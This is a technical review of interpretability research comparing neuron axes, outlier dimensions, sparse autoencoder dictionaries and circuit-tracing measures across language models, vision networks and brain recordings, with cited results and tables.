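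Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied what outliers do in the last layers of eight models. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, defined as coordinates that were extreme on at least half of inputs. In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 outliers, out of 5,120 coordinates, reduced next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because zeroing a large coordinate changes the activation vector much more than zeroing a small one.

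The kind of damage is better evidence. Without its outliers, Pythia-12B predicted common words less often and used a wider range of words. With only its outliers, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers push the model towards frequent words as a sensible default, and that the other coordinates override them when a rarer word fits better. Five of the eight models clearly showed this pattern. In two others, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers barely affected accuracy.

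Some outlier coordinates do have a function, but it is closer to a constant preference for common words than to a feature such as "this text is French", though some of them vary with how common the predicted word is. The extreme values on the first token are a separate phenomenon, which researchers have linked to the attention that token receives. That attention doesn't seem to require outliers, since Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still concentrated attention on the first tokens.

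## Whether separately trained networks and brains share the same axes

Two networks with the same architecture and training data start from different random weights, so their neurons are initially unrelated. If a layer's axes were arbitrary, both networks could learn the same features, with the same angles between their directions, but each network's features would have their own random orientation, so the activations would match only after a rotation. If something other than chance determines the axes, single neurons in one network should have counterparts in the other. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem predicts such counterparts under certain conditions, but nobody knows how closely real networks meet them. Researchers can look for counterparts without labels and without deciding what any neuron means.

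### A score that pairs neurons

Most measures of similarity between networks can't detect a difference in axes. Representational similarity analysis, for example, measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in network A's activation space and checks whether the same pairs are far apart in network B's. Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Both treat a network and a rotated copy of it as identical.

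Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced the *soft-matching score* to detect differences in axes. They give both networks the same inputs and compute the correlation rᵢⱼ between neuron i in A and neuron j in B. The score is the largest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight on each pair. No weight can be negative. The weights for each neuron in A must add up to 1 divided by the number of neurons in A, and the same rule applies to B. If the networks have equal numbers of neurons, the best choice pairs each neuron with exactly one partner, and the score is the average correlation within the pairs.

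Suppose A's two neurons store "French" and "dog", which vary independently and by the same amount. If B has the same neurons in the opposite order, the score is 1. If B stores the same features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in B, so the best pairing scores 0.71. The Procrustes distance is zero in both cases.

When the networks differ in size, soft matching can divide a neuron's weight among several partners. Khosla and Williams compare it with a simpler method, semi-matching, which pairs each neuron with its best match even if other neurons have the same match. In their example, networks X and Y have three neurons each, and Z has six, which are copies of X's and Y's. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a perfect match with Z, even though X and Y have nothing in common. Under soft matching, each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, but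 its copy in Z has a weight of only 1/6. Half of X's weight therefore goes to unrelated neurons, and the score is 0.5.

Even unrelated axes get positive scores, because the search chooses the best of many partners. A single score is hard to interpret, so researchers measure how much it falls when they rotate one network's axes.

### Rotating one image classifier against another

Khosla and Williams gradually applied a random rotation, from no rotation to the full one. The score fell steadily for two classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet20, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs from different random starts. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, the score would have stayed level on average. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with another architecture, VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The score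 fell in both early and late layers. They conclude that such networks tend towards similar axes, though not identical ones, and suggest that activation functions such as ReLU may be the reason.

The score can fall under rotation even when single neurons have no counterparts. Suppose every neuron in both networks responds equally to the overall contrast of the image and to something unique to that neuron. Any neuron in A then has a correlation of 0.5 with any neuron in B, so the score is 0.5 although no neuron has a particular partner. A random rotation mixes A's neurons with positive and negative weights, so responses along about half of the new axes fall as contrast rises, and the score drops to about zero. ReLU layers could easily behave like this, because a stronger input tends to raise many activations together. Applying the same test to untrained networks would show how much of the fall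 has this cause, but Khosla and Williams describe only comparisons between trained ones.

### Axes that matter but are not unique

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network could still work well with different axes. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied a random rotation to one layer's weighted sums, just before the activation function. They then froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. In a purely linear network, the later layers could have learned to undo the rotation.

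When Brown and colleagues rotated a layer, the later layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell considerably. The drop was larger when the rotated layer was deeper in the network. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the network did about as badly as one with those layers frozen at random weights. Most of what training had put into these layers was therefore useful only on their original axes, because after a rotation the activation function acts on the wrong mixtures of signals.

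This is good evidence that a trained network computes along its own axes, as the computational-unit reading holds. But it doesn't show that those axes are better than others, because the rotated layer was frozen. If its weights had been trained too, they could have adapted to the rotation.

Brown and colleagues then compared separately trained networks. They paired the neurons one to one, as soft matching does for networks of equal size, in versions of ResNet20 up to 32 times the usual width. The match stayed far from perfect and hardly changed with width. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. They conclude that a network needs suitable axes but doesn't require one particular set.

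In earlier work, reordering one network's neurons to match another's and then averaging their weights could produce a network that performed almost as well as the originals, at least on CIFAR-10 and at large widths. This seemed to show that wide networks differ only in the order of their neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering, and that even averaging a trained network with a random one does less harm as width increases. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, which would explain much of why averaging works better in them, even if their neurons match no more closely.

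Khosla and Williams found shared axes and Brown and colleagues found little convergence, but they used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated copies, while Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. An untrained network's activity may vary mostly with a few simple properties of the input, such as brightness, which would make it easy to find a well-correlated partner for any neuron. Training could reduce this kind of agreement while increasing the agreement that depends on the axes.

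De Varda and colleagues saw both changes in their pairs of Pythia language models. In every model size except the smallest, the match between coordinates peaked after about 500 to 2,000 training steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. Meanwhile, the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones slowly grew.

Brown and colleagues also made networks agree more closely by giving them the same early layers. They trained one network, copied its first two blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. This clearly improved the match between the two networks' neurons in ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier with a residual stream, and in a vision transformer. Later layers' axes apparently depend partly on those of earlier layers, so chance differences in the early layers could affect the axes throughout a network.

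### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for counterparts among the MLP neurons of language models. They used five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They also found the most strongly correlated of a set of random mixtures of neurons. A neuron's *excess correlation* is

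average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

They called a neuron universal if this was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and many of the remaining neurons could still match better than a random mixture does. A neuron's best correlation usually differed little from one model to another.

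The recurring neurons behaved much as monosemantic neurons should. Their weighted sums were usually negative and occasionally very high, with high kurtosis, while the other neurons' sums were close to Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues measured these sums before the activation function, so that layer's nonlinearity did not produce the difference. Many of the neurons also had a clear meaning. Some responded to one letter and, more weakly, to tokens that began with it. Of the 26 letters, 18 had such a neuron. Others responded when the previous token contained a comma, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. In later layers, nearly all the recurring neurons had a recognisable effect on the output, such as lowering the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket.

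The measure may favour neurons of this kind. A random mixture of neurons can track a broad signal such as position in the text fairly well, which leaves little room for excess correlation, but it rarely tracks something as specific as a single letter. The clear meanings of the recurring neurons are therefore not a fair sample of what neurons in general represent.

A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons in five GPT-2 models during training. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction error. However, Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing one may change the model more than removing a typical neuron would.

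Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. But even networks with perfect axis alignment would share few neurons if they represented different features. Suppose there are 10,000 equally useful features, and each of two networks represents a random 1,000 of them, one per neuron. Every neuron would be monosemantic, yet only about 10% of the neurons in one network would have a counterpart in the other. The share would be higher if some features were much more useful than others. A low share is therefore much weaker evidence against the idea that each network stores features on its neurons than against the idea that all networks learn the same neurons.

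### Recurring coordinates in the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues also compared models' residual streams. The theorem on shared neurons does not apply to these. They gave 627 sentences to Pythia-160M and 12 other models. One of the 12 was a second Pythia-160M trained with a different random seed, and the rest came from other families, including Mamba, an architecture without attention. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, leaving out the first token because of its extreme values.

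They matched each coordinate in one model to a coordinate in the other, using the same method they had used to match axes to linguistic labels. They did this in both directions and averaged the results. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount. Their shared architecture and size thus increased their overall similarity without noticeably increasing the part that depended on the axes.

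That part is small, since more than 90% of the correlation survived the rotation, and it may not be spread evenly over the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues used semi-matching, which lets many coordinates in one model match the same coordinate in the other. A few coordinates that cleanly track a widely shared property, such as sentence length, could therefore produce much of the average advantage.

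Adam could explain why some residual coordinates are special, but it can't alone explain why they recur across models. It applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it doesn't determine which properties of the text end up on single coordinates. De Varda and colleagues propose that MLP neurons explain the recurrence. Adam's separate step sizes also apply to the weights through which MLP neurons write to the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may inherit what they respond to, and if those neurons recur in other models, so will the coordinate. Shared axes in the stream would then partly be a weak copy of shared axes in the MLPs, though nobody has yet tested this.

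### Shared axes in brains

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report consistent axes between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. The full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers vision and hearing. The shared axes also had advantages, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to later stages and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

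In visual cortex, these axes include selective responses to faces, places and food, which Srivastava and colleagues note could be explained by the biological importance of those categories. Artificial networks have no biological needs, so if their axes match the brain's, that explanation can't be complete. Any axes they share more likely come from the images and the task.

Some of the brain data come from fMRI, which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so a match between two people's voxels shows that similar neurons cluster together in both brains, but not that single neurons match. Khosla and Williams used fMRI data to show why the choice of measure matters. They compared four image classifiers with three visual pathways in the brains of four people who had looked at 1,000 images. Linear prediction, which allows any mixture of a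 network's neurons, gave similar results for all the pathways and networks, but soft matching showed differences between them. By soft matching, all the classifiers fitted the ventral pathway best, which is consistent with its supposed role in recognising objects, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found much less agreement between people. It reports that most of the dimensions shared by different people's visual cortices become visible only after a separate rotation for each person, and that only about the first ten line up without one. However, that study matched voxels by their position in the brain, whereas soft matching pairs them by their responses, so only soft matching will detect the agreement if two people have voxels with the same responses in slightly different places.

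De Varda and colleagues compared language models with fMRI recordings from the brain's language areas. Nine people had read the same 627 sentences, divided between two experiments. The researchers matched each voxel to a residual coordinate in the same way.

| Experiment | Original axes | Random rotation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | about 17% |
| 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | about 27% |

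Rotation lowered the average correlation for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are very low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, which the table uses, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. When de Varda and colleagues used all the voxels in the language areas, the original axes scored about a third of the way from random rotations to the best rotation they could find.

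In the study of vision and hearing, the original axes were much closer to the best possible ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each part of the network to serve many purposes, from grammar to meaning, which would favour mixed responses. But the two studies also looked at different kinds of layer, because convolutional networks apply a nonlinearity to each neuron and the residual stream does not. Applying the same score to a language model's MLP neurons, or to a vision transformer's residual stream, would help separate the effect of language from that of the layer.

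### What could make axes recur

The rotation tests show that random starting weights cannot fully explain the axes in the networks tested. They do not show that the axes correspond to separate properties of the world, because the networks also share architectures, optimisers and often training data. Using the same activation function on similar data could produce similar axes each time.

Researchers could test how much the optimiser contributes to the original axes' advantage in the residual stream by training pairs of models with an optimiser that treats all directions alike. If the starting weights also favoured no direction, any remaining advantage would have to come from the architecture, such as separate normalisation scales for each coordinate. This test would not work for MLP neurons, whose axes are special whatever the optimiser.

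Shared neurons can also be polysemantic. When features are correlated, separately trained toy networks overlap much the same features, so two language models could both put "French" and "dice" on one neuron. De Varda and colleagues similarly note about their own result that a coordinate can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to other things.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect differences in rare features. Suppose a neuron in each of two models activates at 1 for the same common feature, present on 1% of tokens. Each neuron also activates at 1 for ten rare features, each present on 0.01% of tokens, and the neurons share none of these. If all the features are independent, the neurons' correlation is still about 0.91.

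Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons within a single model that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that responded to the start of a text, but very few had nearly identical weights. One explanation they consider is that such neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. If so, a neuron that recurs in all five models may have the same main meaning in each but different minor ones.

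## Learned dictionaries compared with neurons in language models

A method that can learn any direction should find the neuron axes, or directions close to them, if features lie along those axes, and directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons if features lie elsewhere. In language models, researchers have mostly tested this with sparse autoencoders, but a simpler tool came first.

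### Probes limited to a few neurons

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a labelled feature from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to a small number of neurons and varied that number. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some features seemed to have their own neurons, including one for French text. In the early layers, many features, such as the phrase "social security", were clear only in a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to other things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call some of these early-layer features compelling examples of features that may be in superposition.

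Even when a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, each neuron may still be monosemantic. For example, if ten neurons each respond to a different breed of dog, a probe for "dog" needs all ten. Probes are also limited to features that somebody thought to label.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues avoided labels by training sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and concentrated on one with 4,096.

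One dictionary entry was active on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry and 98% of those that activated it strongly. None of the 512 neurons was similarly specific to Arabic script. Only one neuron had Arabic in any of the 20 examples that activated it most, and in only one of them. The neuron that best matched the entry's activation responded to a mixture of other non-English languages.

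The entry's direction has length 1, and 27 neurons have an absolute weight of at least 0.1 in it. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 12 such weights, and a neuron axis has one. The entry's direction is therefore somewhat more concentrated than a random one but still far from a neuron axis.

Bricken and colleagues picked this example because it was easy to check. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, measured alignment across a whole dictionary for a different one-layer model, in a comment published with the paper. Of the directions, 4% were each explained well by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons. Nanda also found that the neuron axes still stood out in their kurtosis. These findings are compatible because a nonlinearity can shape activity along the axes even when most learned directions don't align with them.

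This is the most direct evidence that features lie off the neuron axes, but it assumes that the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses, and the sparsity penalty can tilt them. If one neuron stores "not English" and another stores "Arabic", each at strength 1, Arabic text gives (1, 1) and other foreign text gives (1, 0). A dictionary aligned with the neurons needs two active entries for Arabic text, with a total strength of 2. If the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces the "Arabic" axis, the dictionary needs only one, with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but the tilted one has a lower penalty. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the "Arabic" entry now also represents "not English", and the general entry is inactive on Arabic text. A dictionary can therefore contain directions that lie off the axes even when the network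 stores each feature on a single neuron.

### Ratings of entries and neurons

Bricken and colleagues also compared how easy dictionary entries and neurons were to interpret. Bricken's coauthor Adam Jermyn scored 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a neuron.

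In a second test, Anthropic's language model Claude read an explanation of a dictionary entry or neuron and judged which next tokens that entry or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than the first test that the entries matter to the network, because the dictionary was trained only on activations, not on their effects.

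The low ratings for neurons are not by themselves evidence of superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess between three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

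Dictionary entries also had closer counterparts than neurons did in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 for entries and 0.46 for neurons. Each entry had eight times as many candidates to match with as each neuron, which raises its correlation somewhat.

### Larger models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes parallel work on the residual stream and an MLP layer of a six-layer model. Bricken and colleagues report that scores based on a language model's explanations were again substantially better for dictionary entries than for neurons.

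Templeton and colleagues then showed that the method scales. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. One entry responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstract subjects such as deception or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text. Changing an entry's strength changed the model's output in ways that fitted the entry's interpretation.

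The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues concede that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the entries faithfully capture the model's computations.

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so directions off its axes are weak evidence about MLP neurons. Templeton and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, between dictionary entries and the neurons in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the entries they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. A few neurons together might still produce such an entry, but no single neuron matches it closely.

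### Similar scores from partly random directions

High scores would be good evidence for a dictionary's directions if poor directions scored badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting what training could change. One version kept each direction within 37 degrees of its random starting point, another froze the directions at random values, and a third froze the encoder at random values. The results below are for dictionaries with 73,728 entries, about 160 of them active at a time, on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. Each probe in the third column used only the entry that best separated a labelled concept.

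| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 37° of random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one in the second row scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't be used to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features, though they describe this as a criticism of the evaluations and not of sparse autoencoders.

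The interpretability and probing scores depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. In the second and third rows, training could still adjust the encoder freely. It could therefore produce an entry that detects Arabic text accurately but adds a largely random direction to the reconstruction. So being able to explain clearly when an entry is active is not evidence that its direction is right.

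The 37-degree limit is also looser than it seems. A direction at the edge of its allowed range can overlap with a feature by about 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically overlap by 0.02. This is true even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the starting points. The second row shows that a rough approximation to the learned directions does nearly as well as the directions themselves, but not that random directions do.

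The editing score also needs a baseline. In this test, researchers take the entries active on the word "Tokyo" and copy some of their values to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Fixed random directions scored 0.55, barely higher. In a later layer of the same model, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so the test could not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there.

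The second row's score of 0.73 is harder to dismiss. It probably results from the way the test learns which group of entries to copy. A large group can together produce the right change even if no single entry has the right direction, so successful editing doesn't establish that the entries are separate units in the network.

Across models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training improves the directions, but on these tests the improvement is often small.

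Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions, while the fourth recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

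This setup may be harder than the real problem because its features interfere more. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about 0.45 in each reading, against a signal of about 1. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.26. Still, the experiment shows directly that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions.

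### Interpretable directions without learned computation

Heap and colleagues approached the same problem from the other side, with fully trained dictionaries on transformers whose weights were random. Their finding that interpretability scores were often similar for random and trained transformers has a simple possible explanation. Suppose the vector for a token is x = Dz, where z is a list of sparse features of the token and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

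Wx = (WD)z.

After an input passes through a random network, its sparse features are still present, but in new directions. A dictionary could find them and their descriptions would be accurate, although the network only passed them along. Random MLPs also made word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely, so a random network may add some apparent structure of its own.

A further control supports the view that consistent tokens are enough. Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so a word such as "dog" no longer had a stable representation. Interpretability scores then fell to about chance.

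Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the objection by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a dictionary on the result. Many entries responded to single tokens, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for most of the others. This doesn't conflict with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found a wider gap between trained and random models when the models were small. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show what dictionaries learn about trained models. The variety of words that activated each entry did distinguish trained models from random ones.

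A dictionary entry may be interpretable without being something the network computed. An entry for a single word, for example, may just reflect the input. That explanation is much less plausible for an entry that responds to deception in several languages, because the words have little in common.

### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

If a layer has one true set of features, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should both learn it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of about 33,000 entries for an MLP in Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 entries for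 an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

A defender of dictionaries could argue that each one samples from a larger pool of real features, but the features can't all have the same chance of being sampled. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer. If every entry had a 42% chance of turning up in any other dictionary, only about 1% of entries would be missing from all eight of the others, but about 35% were missing. Some entries must turn up in nearly every dictionary, while many others hardly ever recur.

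Dictionary entries that don't recur across training runs could be rare features that any single run is likely to miss, or products of the training procedure. There is some evidence for each. Entries found in more dictionaries had better explanations on average, but some found in only one were easy to interpret, such as an entry for "the" and similar words in legal text.

Dictionaries that used ReLU and a penalty on total activation strength, as Bricken and colleagues' did, agreed more than those that kept a fixed number of entries active. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Even when the activations in theory determine the feature directions, training can get stuck on a different dictionary that reconstructs the activations about as well.

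Dictionaries of different sizes also divide features differently. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one entry responded to base64-encoded data. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three for base64: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred entries for "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries summarise what large ones describe in detail. If so, dictionaries of different sizes can all describe a layer correctly, and none of them is its only feature basis.

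Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend dictionaries on similar terms in *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. They argue that the disappointing results come mostly from tasks where researchers already know the concept, and that dictionaries are good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for. That defence seems right, but it would hold even if the dictionary's directions were not the network's own units.

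### Neurons on the same benchmarks

All these controls vary the dictionary or the model. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the dictionary out and scored MLP neurons on the same tests. They treated each neuron's activation as the strength of an entry and its outgoing weights as the entry's direction. In a second version, they kept only the ten largest activations for each token. These are the probing results for the middle layers of two models:

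| Activations used | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Transcoder | 0.85 | not reported |
| All neurons | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Ten largest neuron activations | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Dictionaries had at most a small advantage across the full set of benchmarks. Ye and colleagues also searched by hand for meaningful concepts and found them about as easily among neurons as among dictionary entries.

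The bottom row shows that this benchmark has little room to reveal a difference between neurons and dictionaries, because a random model scores 0.84 and the best method scores 0.88. Similar caution applies to a test on which neurons beat dictionaries. It measures how often a simple concept, such as words beginning with "S", gets absorbed into more specific entries. Neurons scored almost zero, where zero is the best possible result, but so did the random models.

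The neurons did worse when limited to ten per token, explaining only 16% of the variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the sparse autoencoders. That limit is severe, since Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries had 80 to 320 active entries. A fair test of which description is more compact would allow neurons and dictionaries the same number of active units.

Neurons did surprisingly well here, given that the median neuron scored 0 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings. The models differ greatly in size, and Bricken and colleagues' model has ReLU neurons while Gemma and Llama have gated ones. The tests also differ, because a probe can search thousands of neurons for the one that best fits a label, whereas Jermyn had to explain whichever neuron came up. A layer can easily contain one good neuron for each of a few dozen popular concepts even if most of its neurons are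 hard to interpret.

Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original MLP, and suggest that the transcoder may be creating features that the MLP doesn't have. Superposition would produce the same result, since a feature spread over many neurons would not resemble any one of them. Comparing the two sets of directions can't show which explanation is right. On the benchmarks, neurons score nearly as well as dictionaries, so a dictionary's good scores are not by themselves a reason to abandon the neuron axes.

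### Features that fill a plane

Neurons and dictionary entries are both single directions, but some features may need more than one. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. They found these circles by grouping dictionary entries with similar directions. Moving two days ahead from any day is a turn of two-sevenths of the way round the circle. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's activations to a different point on the circle, its answers to questions such as which day is two days after Monday changed accordingly. A dictionary could give each day its own entry, but those entries would leave out the order of the days, which the model uses. Such a feature has no single direction to compare with a neuron axis. At most, two neurons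 could span the plane of the circle, and any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane would describe the circle equally well.

### What takes an intervention to establish

A good reconstruction shows that a set of directions can describe most of a layer's activity. The neurons reconstruct that activity perfectly if all of them may be active, so a reconstruction score is informative only alongside the number of active entries. A stricter test is to replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues did this with their main dictionary and kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions. The reconstruction therefore preserves much of what the rest of the model uses. But any other dictionary that gave the same reconstruction would have the same effect, so this test can't distinguish between them.

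Interpretability scores can establish that a dictionary entry is active under conditions that people can describe and recognise in new text. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom because the network may not use what the probe detects. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

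Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and that holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. These effects show that the model uses something along the entry's direction, but not that the direction is exactly right. If later layers respond in proportion to a feature's strength, a change along a direction that overlaps with the feature's direction by 0.6 still has 60% of the full effect.

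To find the right direction among several candidates, researchers could make changes of equal size along a dictionary entry's direction, along the best-matching neuron, and along the rival entry from a dictionary trained with another seed. They would then measure how much each change affected the predicted behaviour and how much it disturbed everything else. If changes along one direction consistently had a larger effect on that behaviour and disturbed the rest less, that would be evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit.

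One advantage of neurons over dictionary entries is that the network actually computes each neuron's activation and writes it to the residual stream, whatever the activation means. An experiment on a dictionary entry has to show, among other things, that the network also computes and writes that entry's activation.

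## Circuits traced through neurons and through learned features

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Circuits let researchers compare neurons with dictionary entries by what they do rather than by what activates them. A circuit for a simple behaviour should need only a few units if the units match the parts that the network computes with, and many more if each part is spread over several units.

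### How to trace a circuit

Arora and colleagues traced circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B using a standard grammar test. The test consists of pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is". In some pairs, other words separate the noun from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The model's score is how much it favours the correct verb form over the incorrect one.

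To trace a circuit, researchers choose a type of unit, such as MLP neurons, and estimate how much each unit affects the score. They keep the units with the largest effects and ablate the rest by fixing them at their average activations. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, because it may matter at only one.

Two measures show how well the circuit accounts for the behaviour:

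faithfulness = (C − N)/(M − N)

completeness = (R − N)/(M − N)

Here M is the intact model's score, N is the score with every unit ablated, C is the score with only the circuit working, and R is the score with everything except the circuit working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better. Suppose M is 4, N is 0, C is 3.6 and R is 2. Faithfulness is then 0.9, because the circuit alone reaches 90% of the intact model's score. Completeness is 0.5, because the rest of the model reaches half of that score.

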